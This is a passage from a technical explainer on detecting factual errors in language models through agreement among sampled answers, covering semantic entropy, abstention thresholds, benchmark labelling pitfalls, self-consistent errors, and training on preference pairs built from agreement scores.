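The table compares this with other ways ten samples can fall. The last column assumes that the question has one right answer.

| Grouping of ten samples | Semantic entropy | Samples that must be wrong |
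|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | at least 1 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | at least 5 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | at least 3 |
| All different | 2.30 | at least 9 |

Ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong. The middle rows show that entropy does not always rise with the number of samples that must be wrong. A 5–5 split scores lower than a 7–2–1 split because entropy also grows with the number of different meanings. A yes-or-no question cannot score above 0.69, even if the model guesses at random. Comparing entropies is therefore safest among questions with similar ranges of possible answers.

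### How well it finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT-30B, a pretrained model without post-training, on TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory, and CoQA, where the questions are about a supplied passage. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's ten samples per question contained an average of 1.89 different meanings when it answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered wrongly.

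The *Nature* study tested six post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

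Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Three alternatives did worse:

- Entropy computed on the exact wording instead of the meaning reached 0.691.
- Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698.
- A classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers reached 0.687.

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Post-training can weaken calibration, but in these six models it left enough variation between samples to be useful.

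An AUROC of 0.79 also means that about one time in five, a random right answer looked more suspect than a random wrong one. Part of this shortfall is expected, because Farquhar and colleagues built the method to find inconsistent errors, which they call confabulations, but counted every wrong answer in the test, including self-consistent ones. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

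The result does not extend to every model. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four small models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, the reverse of what the method predicts. A different consistency score, based on how many claims the samples share, had an AUROC of 0.638, and asking the model to evaluate its own answer had 0.688. The cause of the reversal isn't clear. Hallucination rates varied 37-fold across the three subject areas, so pooling them may have distorted the comparison. Even so, a developer working with a very small model should check the direction of the score before relying on it.

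### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single point. Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would almost always put each in its own group and give the maximum entropy. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about work.

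Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each claim back into questions. They tested this on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage:

1. GPT-4 lists the separate claims in the biography.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the specific fact.
3. It answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
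4. An entailment model groups the three new answers together with the original claim, and the entropy of the groups is the score for that question.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

Like the ETH procedure, the method hides a fact and has the model fill it in again, but it collects 18 new answers for each claim instead of one. A biography with seven claims therefore needs 126 new answers.

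The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Measuring semantic entropy identified the false ones considerably better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. GPT-4 supplied the information in both cases, so its repeated answers were evidently a better guide to what it didn't know than its direct judgment was.

Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions. Refusals needed a special rule, because a model that always replied "unknown" would otherwise get a perfect score for agreement. If more than half the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "not available", Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum.

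Step 4 can also give the same entropy whether the new answers contradict the original claim or mostly repeat it. Suppose a biography says that someone was born in 1871, and the three new answers are all 1867. Counting the original, the groups have one and three members, and the entropy is 0.56. If two of the new answers are 1871 and one is 1867, the group sizes and the entropy are the same. A score in the style of SelfCheckGPT, the share of new answers that conflict with the claim, would be 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. Entropy measures how unsure the model is about a question, and is less useful for judging whether a particular answer is the odd one out.

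### How many samples, and at what temperature

More samples make it less likely that an unstable answer passes by chance. If a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability $p$, all $n$ samples will repeat it with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.6$, that is 7.8% with five samples and 0.6% with ten. For $p = 0.95$, it is still 60% with ten samples and 36% with twenty, so it takes many samples to expose an error that the model almost always makes.

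Experiments also show diminishing returns from more samples. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of fresh biographies from 20 to 4, the prompting method's correlation with the annotators' scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and ten has become the usual number. Since ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes drawing more samples for harder prompts than for easy ones, using a running estimate of how the model's answers are distributed over meanings.

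The temperature has to be high enough for the samples to differ, but if it is too high, they differ even when the model can answer correctly. Temperature strongly affects how often samples agree. For example, suppose that at temperature 1 a one-token answer has probability 0.6 and two alternatives have 0.2 each. The chance that ten samples all give the most likely answer is then 0.6%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of that answer rises to 0.82, and the chance that all ten samples give it rises to 13%. Scores from different temperatures are therefore not comparable, and a developer who changes the temperature has to choose a new threshold.

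Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their *Nature* study and reported that the details of sampling made little difference. The two studies used different models, so each temperature may have suited the models it was used with. Farquhar and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer, not on the ones they sampled for comparison. They drew that answer at a temperature of 0.1, so it was close to the model's best guess.

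### Which answers count as the same

Every agreement score depends on a rule for deciding which answers match. The simplest rule, exact match, counts two answers as the same only if their text is identical. It takes almost no computation and requires no judgment about meaning, so it suits multiple-choice questions and numbers in a fixed format. It fails for ordinary sentences because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

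An entailment model handles different wordings and takes little compute to run. Kuhn and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters, and when they checked 300 of its judgments by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group usually takes far fewer comparisons, and only nine if all ten agree.

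A general language model can also judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it takes more compute. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for full-sentence answers because it agreed well with human raters. The small entailment model worked better for the short answers about claims in biographies. For those, they loosened its rule to count two answers as the same if one implied the other and neither contradicted the other.

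That looser rule helps when correct answers differ in how specific they are. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a LLaMA 2 model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the strict rule treated them as different meanings and the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. But a rule that is too loose merges conflicting answers and hides the disagreement.

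Graded similarity avoids a hard choice between "same" and "different". One such score, the spectral count, treats the answers as points in a network. The link between two answers has a weight equal to the average of the two entailment probabilities, one in each direction. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get a weight of about one half. The score is then

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i)$$

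where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how its points connect. If the answers fall into three cleanly separated groups, three eigenvalues are zero and $U$ equals 3. If the groups partly overlap, $U$ takes a value in between.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared this count with other scores on five models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The count was among the best at flagging wrong answers, as was kernel language entropy, a more elaborate graded method. It also ranked ahead of ordinary semantic entropy. Hard groups still have the advantage that anyone can look at them and see why a question got its score. The more elaborate graded methods also have extra settings to choose.

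### Meanings that have not come up yet

Ten samples may not include every answer a model would give. If the model has a dozen possible answers to a question, some will be missing, and the entropy will come out too low. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing entropies from ten samples with those from a hundred.

Their correction relies on the same idea of Turing's that bounds the error rate for birthdays: things seen exactly once indicate how much remains unseen. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, one answer out of ten belongs to a meaning that occurred only once. The estimated share of unseen answers is therefore 1/10, and the coverage $C$, the share that the known meanings account for, is 0.9. A formula from ecology, where it helps to estimate the diversity of species, then corrects the entropy:

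$$H = -\sum_i \frac{C p_i \log (C p_i)}{1-(1-C p_i)^n}$$

The numerator lowers each group's probability to leave some for meanings that were not sampled. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings. In the example, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with the spectral count, using whichever gives the larger number of meanings. They tested the combined estimate on Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3.5 models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. With ten samples, it came closer to the hundred-sample entropy than the uncorrected score did, for every model and all four question sets. The squared error fell by about a third on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by more than half on a set of biomedical questions.

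The estimated number of meanings, used alone, was better at flagging wrong answers than the corrected entropy. Kuhn and colleagues had found that the raw count of meanings did worse than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA against 0.83. The raw count leaves out meanings that don't appear in the samples, which may explain the difference.

However, a more accurate estimate of the number of meanings doesn't always detect errors better. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined the same two components in another way and tested the result on OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their estimate of the number of meanings was the most accurate at every sample size. At five samples it also gave the best average AUROC, 0.694 against 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. At ten samples uncorrected entropy scored higher, 0.705 against 0.694. The correction is therefore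 useful when a developer can draw only a few samples.

No correction of this kind affects the worst case, in which all ten answers agree. No meaning appears just once in that case, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy remains zero.

### Predicting the score from a single answer

Most of the computation in semantic entropy goes into sampling the answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this sampling by using a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the score from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token.

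To train a probe, Kossen and colleagues had a model answer up to 2,000 questions and stored a hidden state for each. They also sampled ten answers to every question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, then fitted the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. This requires a set of questions but no reference answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question and adds almost no computation to generating it.

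In tests on Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 models, the probes predicted whether entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. The highest values were on biomedical questions and are partly an artefact, because many of those are yes-or-no questions. That format limits the entropy, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, and the results are a better sign that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, from around 0.9, even though the probe had been trained on questions without passages.

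The probes also work on the hidden state just before the model writes its first word, though slightly less well. A system could use them to decline a question without generating anything.

The probes detected wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy did. A fairer comparison is with a probe that uses the same amount of compute but is trained directly on right and wrong answers. The two probes did about equally well on familiar kinds of question. On question sets that neither had seen in training, the entropy probe's AUROC was 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states than truth, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself while truth depends on the outside world. Because the entropy probe measures uncertainty rather than truth, it will miss the false answers that semantic entropy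 misses. It also needs access to the model's internals, which only the developers have for most commercial chatbots.

### Comparing several versions of a model

All these scores use samples from one model, or a prediction of what such samples would show. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) instead compares several versions of a model. Each version adds a different adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the same unchanged model. The adapters are trained on the same data but with different settings, and each assigns its own probability to every candidate answer.

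The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to it is higher than the highest probability that any adapter assigns to a rival. If the adapters all give one date a probability between 50% and 70%, and none gives any other date more than 40%, the system answers with the first date. If one adapter instead gives the first date only 45% and another date 55%, the system returns both dates as possibilities. The rule needs no threshold, unlike semantic entropy, which always needs one.

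Manchingal and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions that came with a supporting text. It was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy when both methods answered the same share of questions. It can catch an error that a model repeats only because fine-tuning happened to settle on one of several plausible answers, since another adapter may settle on a different one. But all the adapters share the same underlying model, so they would probably agree on a myth that it learned in pretraining.

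## Using the score as a filter, and the false answers it lets through

Before a system can act on an agreement score, a developer has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with the answers that score below it.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual method is to take a few hundred questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and compute a score for each answer. Each threshold then has a coverage, the share of questions the system would still answer, and an error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage and, if the score is informative, the error rate.

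The table shows this for an invented set of 1,000 questions with ten samples each. The model answers 300 questions wrongly, and for 100 of those, all ten samples give the same false answer. The last three columns give the total points if a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses one, three or nine points.

| Answer only if | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
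|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 700 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 400 | −200 | −2,000 |
| At least 7 samples agree | 660 | 180 | 84% | 21% | 480 | 120 | −960 |
| All 10 samples agree | 560 | 100 | 66% | 15% | 460 | 260 | −340 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring full agreement cuts the error rate from 30% to about 15% but also discards 140 correct answers. No threshold can separate the 100 remaining errors from the 560 remaining correct answers, because they all have a perfect score.

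The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, penalties of one, three and nine points correspond to confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The lenient threshold scores best when the penalty is one point, and the strict one when it is three. When the penalty is nine points, the system scores best by never answering, because its 15% error rate exceeds the 10% that a 90% target allows.

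Instead of abstaining on the 340 questions whose answers fail the strict threshold, the system could look up the answers. If its source were always right, it would then answer all 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. Searching takes time and money, so it makes sense to search only for the third of questions where the samples disagree, but this leaves the self-consistent errors uncorrected.

A third option is majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but the majority among eleven samples is right 75% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, a single sample is right 40% of the time and the majority only 25%. Voting therefore makes the model's most common answer more likely to be returned, whether or not it is right.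 It changes nothing when all the samples agree, and it helps most when the errors are scattered over many different answers, because the right answer can then win with well under half the samples.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold may look good on 200 labelled questions partly by luck. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, add a margin for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to agreement scores:

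1. Have the model answer at temperature zero, then draw ten more samples at temperature 0.9.
2. Ask the model how many of the ten match the first answer. This count is the score.
3. Do the same for $n$ labelled questions. For each possible threshold, count the questions $W$ that the system would answer wrongly instead of abstaining.
4. Choose the most lenient threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

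where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will tolerate. The left side is what the error rate would be if the next question joined the labelled set and the system got it wrong, so the rule prepares for the worst case. With only ten labelled questions, the left side can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%. A developer who wants 5% must then collect more questions or have the system always abstain.

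A version that takes more compute compares all the samples with each other and returns the one with the most matches, which combines majority voting with a filter.

The method guarantees that, on average, the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This fails if the developer labels trivia questions and users then ask about medicine. The labels must also be correct. The average includes the choice of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested stricter rules that hold with 95% probability.

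The method was tested on Gemini Pro with 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With 3,200 labelled puzzles and an error tolerance of 10%, the system abstained on 11% and answered 6.5% wrongly. A filter based on the model's own token probabilities also stayed within the tolerance but abstained on 22%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two filters did about equally well. Token probabilities are a poor guide for long answers because they depend heavily on length.

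The guarantee counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the invented example, a tolerance of 11% selects the full-agreement threshold. The system then gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, but 15% of the answers users receive are wrong. With a tolerance of 5%, the system never answers. The method can meet the guarantee with any score, even a useless one, by abstaining more, so the guarantee doesn't measure how well agreement separates true answers from false ones.

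Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about how often the answers they actually receive are right. Their method reverses the choice. The developer sets the share of questions $a$ that the system should answer, and the method computes a lower limit on accuracy:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{a + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

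Here $c$ of the $n$ labelled answers are right, and $k$ is a lower limit on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. In the invented example, $k$ is about 0.8, $a$ is 0.66 and $c/n$ is 0.7, which gives roughly 85%, matching the accuracy in the table. The formula treats accuracy on the labelled questions as the model's true accuracy, so the limit is approximate when the set is small.

This method also works with any score. Xu and colleagues used token probabilities, adjusted for how strongly the layers thought to store facts had shaped the answer. On average over six question sets, 25% of the answers given were still wrong, the lowest share among the methods they compared.

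### How tests of detectors mislead

A threshold's accuracy depends on the labels used to set it, and labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow. Many researchers have instead used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. A common rule marks an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score against the reference is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong.

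*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, with human judgments of 200 answers, each judged by three people. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini.

The study then retested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using the judge's labels. The AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on a set of real Google searches. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure. Measured from the starting value, the drop is about 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUROC over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and barely changed for Llama.

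Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE marked nearly every answer longer than 100 tokens as wrong, whether or not it was true, so any detector that responded to length appeared to find errors. In one experiment, repeating the sentences of an answer raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length still helped identify wrong answers with the better labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama, the variation in length among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, average length had an AUROC of 0.713, against 0.732. Semantic entropy needs ten samples and an entailment model, so it should clearly outperform a word count, but its AUROC was only about 0.02 higher. Length is also a fragile signal, because asking for brief answers changes their length without making them any truer.

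Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had also encountered the labelling problem. When they checked 100 of the long puzzle answers by hand, they found that one word-overlap measure had misjudged 45. They switched to a language-model judge and set its cutoff so that it made four mistakes.

#### Refusals that count as errors

*The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, a common choice that makes detection look easier than it is. A reader can already see that "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" is doubtful. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent detection methods on a Gemma and a Llama model, and separated openly uncertain replies like this one from confident errors. The methods flagged the uncertain replies more often, so a test that pools the two overstates how well they detect confident errors, which are the dangerous ones.

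Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that confident errors should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

#### Answers hidden in the prompt

A detector can score well on some test sets without using the language model at all. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six test sets, four of which put both the right and the wrong answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers' own detector, a probe on hidden states, scored 0.96 on the same set but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

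HaluBench, another of the six sets, doesn't put the answers in the prompt. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with fresh samples, averaged 0.56 there over twelve models, barely better than guessing. Two kinds of probe trained on labelled errors averaged 0.88. Part of their lead may still come from a shortcut, since the wording comparison reached 0.77 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to the supplied passages, nearly every method was close to chance.

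These results are much worse than the ones SelfCheckGPT first reported for biographies written by GPT-3, probably partly because the errors are of a different kind. SelfCheckGPT also did poorly on TruthfulQA, averaging 0.54. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, which tend to produce self-consistent errors.

#### Thresholds that don't carry over

A detector can also work on one subject and fail on another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on HaluBench, and it scored 0.80 on other questions from the same set, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

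Cherif's *HalluScan*, the comparison of detectors on small models, shows the same problem with thresholds. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, but only 2.5% of a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Cherif chose thresholds on TruthfulQA and applied them to both sets. The average F1 was 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on the science questions. Flagging every answer would score about 0.96 and 0.05, so the thresholds had done little more than adapt to how common errors were.

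The science set had only five wrong answers out of 200, so its results are imprecise. One detector's AUROC of 0.93 on this set depends on how it ranked those five answers.

Cherif also sorted all 600 answers by how consistent their samples were. About 57% of answers were wrong overall, and 73% were wrong in the least consistent eighth. If a developer had kept only the most consistent eighth, 36% of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. Some of the difference between these groups comes from the mix of subjects.

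### Errors that every sample repeats

Consistent errors like these limit how well any agreement filter can work. To count them in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model answer a question at temperature zero and then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

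The count depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the samples would probably have disagreed on some of these errors, but also on more of the right answers.

Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

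Larger models have to guess fewer rare facts, but they can still learn common misconceptions from their training text. Tan and colleagues mention these misconceptions and biases from later training as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but leave the question open. Whatever the cause, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. If a better model halved the 200 inconsistent errors in the invented example but still made the 100 self-consistent ones, the share of errors that no agreement filter can catch would rise from a third to a half.

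#### Below chance

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. For each question set, they built two tests with the same number of right answers and the same number of errors. The errors were all inconsistent in one test and all self-consistent in the other. They excluded refusals and had Llama 3.1 70B label the answers. A manual check of 300 labels found one mistake, so the test avoids the worst labelling problems.

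The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the four models and two question sets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
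| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors very well, with results between 0.82 and 0.92. On self-consistent errors, the results ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Six of those eight results were below 0.5, meaning that in those cases wrong answers tended to look more trustworthy than right ones.

This follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy, as in the invented example, the AUROC is half of 80%, or 0.40. The samples varied on the other 20%, so those right answers look more suspect than every error in the test. Some results in the study were slightly above 0.5, probably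 because the detector used ten samples of its own, and a few of those could differ even when the original 15 had not.

One of the detectors in *PARALLAX* had the same problem. It measures how much a model's hidden states vary over ten samples, and its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's explanation is that the model repeats myths confidently, so its hidden states vary little when it is wrong. Reversing the score would give 0.73 on that test, but a developer would need to know in advance that users will ask about popular myths.

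A single AUROC for all errors hides this split. If two-thirds of the errors are inconsistent and semantic entropy scores 0.88 on them, while the rest are self-consistent and it scores 0.46, the combined figure is 0.74. That figure suggests a moderately good detector for errors in general, although semantic entropy detects the inconsistent errors very well and the self-consistent ones no better than chance.

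#### Newer evidence

Tan and colleagues' models date from 2024, but studies from 2026 reach similar conclusions. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude from tests with varied prompts that existing detectors measure consistency, not correctness.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models apply a concept the same way when generating an answer as when evaluating one. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' scores on standard benchmarks. This correlation doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it does mean that a developer can't assume a more consistent model is safer.

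Kim and colleagues divided confident errors by whether asking again, with a different wording, instruction or sampling setting, ever produced the right answer. When it never did, the errors were hard for detectors to catch and the hardest to fix, even when the model received outside information. Confusingly, Kim and colleagues call these errors confabulations, a word Farquhar and colleagues used for errors that change from sample to sample. The group overlaps with self-consistent errors but is broader, since it also includes cases where a model gives a different wrong birthday every time.

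### Asking a second model

Two models often make different self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. At that rate, a second model would consistently repeat about ten of the 100 self-consistent errors in the invented example.

One way to use a second model is to sample answers from both models and compare them. This needs only the models' text output, so it works with commercial chatbots, but Tan and colleagues say earlier methods of this kind need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. The second model will also disagree with some right answers because it has gaps in its own knowledge, so rejecting every answer it disagrees with would reduce coverage.

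Tan and colleagues found a cheaper way. They gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, and had it process the text once without writing anything. They then trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the answer was wrong, and combined this with a similar probe on the first model:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of labelled answers.

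The second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes came from the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same one. It also helped a little with inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors remained harder to detect. Even at an AUROC of 0.86, the detector ranks a right answer as more suspect than a wrong one about one time in seven.

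The size of the gain depended on the second model. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen raised this to 0.836, and adding a Llama of the same size raised it to 0.845. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, and Qwen2.5 72B to 0.869. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight was 1, so the smaller model's own hidden states added nothing. Some of the gain therefore comes from using a more knowledgeable model, and a developer whose model is already the strongest available can expect a smaller gain.

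The probes need the hidden states of both models and labelled examples of wrong answers, while an agreement score can work without either. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why such labels matter. In its formal model, training a detector only on true statements is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from example sentences, which has long been known to be impossible in most cases. Adding false statements labelled as false makes reliable detection possible. The theorem assumes the detector gets as many examples as it needs, so it doesn't guarantee that a few thousand labels are enough to detect a myth that both models learned from the same web pages.

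## Building preference pairs from agreement scores

An agreement filter has to draw ten or more samples for every question. A developer can instead draw samples once, before release, use them to rank the model's own answers, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The trained model then generates only one answer per question. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this that later papers have adapted.

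Mistakes do more harm in training than in filtering. A filter that passes a false answer leaves the model unchanged, but training on a preference pair that ranks a false answer above a true one makes the model more likely to give the false one.

### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the model to minimise

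$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio of the two, $\rho(y)$, measures how far training has moved the model on that answer.
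- $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A higher value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the logistic function gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in the large brackets is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. As the gap between the two ratios widens, the loss approaches zero and the pair has less influence on the model.

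The formula comes from reinforcement learning, where the usual objective is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the frozen copy. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the chance of preferring one answer is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards, that term cancels and the DPO loss remains. A developer can therefore train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

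The loss depends on which answer had the higher agreement score, not on the size of the difference or whether that answer was true. It also applies to whole answers, so if the preferred biography contains nine true claims and one false claim that the rejected biography lacks, training makes the false claim more likely along with the true ones.

### From repeated answers to a ranking

Tian and colleagues built their pairs as follows:

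1. Sample several answers to each prompt at temperature 1.
2. Have GPT-3.5 list the separate claims in each answer.
3. Have GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question about the fact it states.
4. Have a language model answer each question 20 times, and group the answers that match.
5. Take the share of answers in the largest group as the claim's score. If 18 of the 20 answers match, the score is 0.90.
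6. Average the scores of all the claims in an answer.
7. Compare every two answers to the same prompt, and mark the one with the higher average as preferred.
8. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The questions in step 3 have to be unambiguous. The claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", and the claim would get a low score even though the model would answer "cello" if asked for the instrument.

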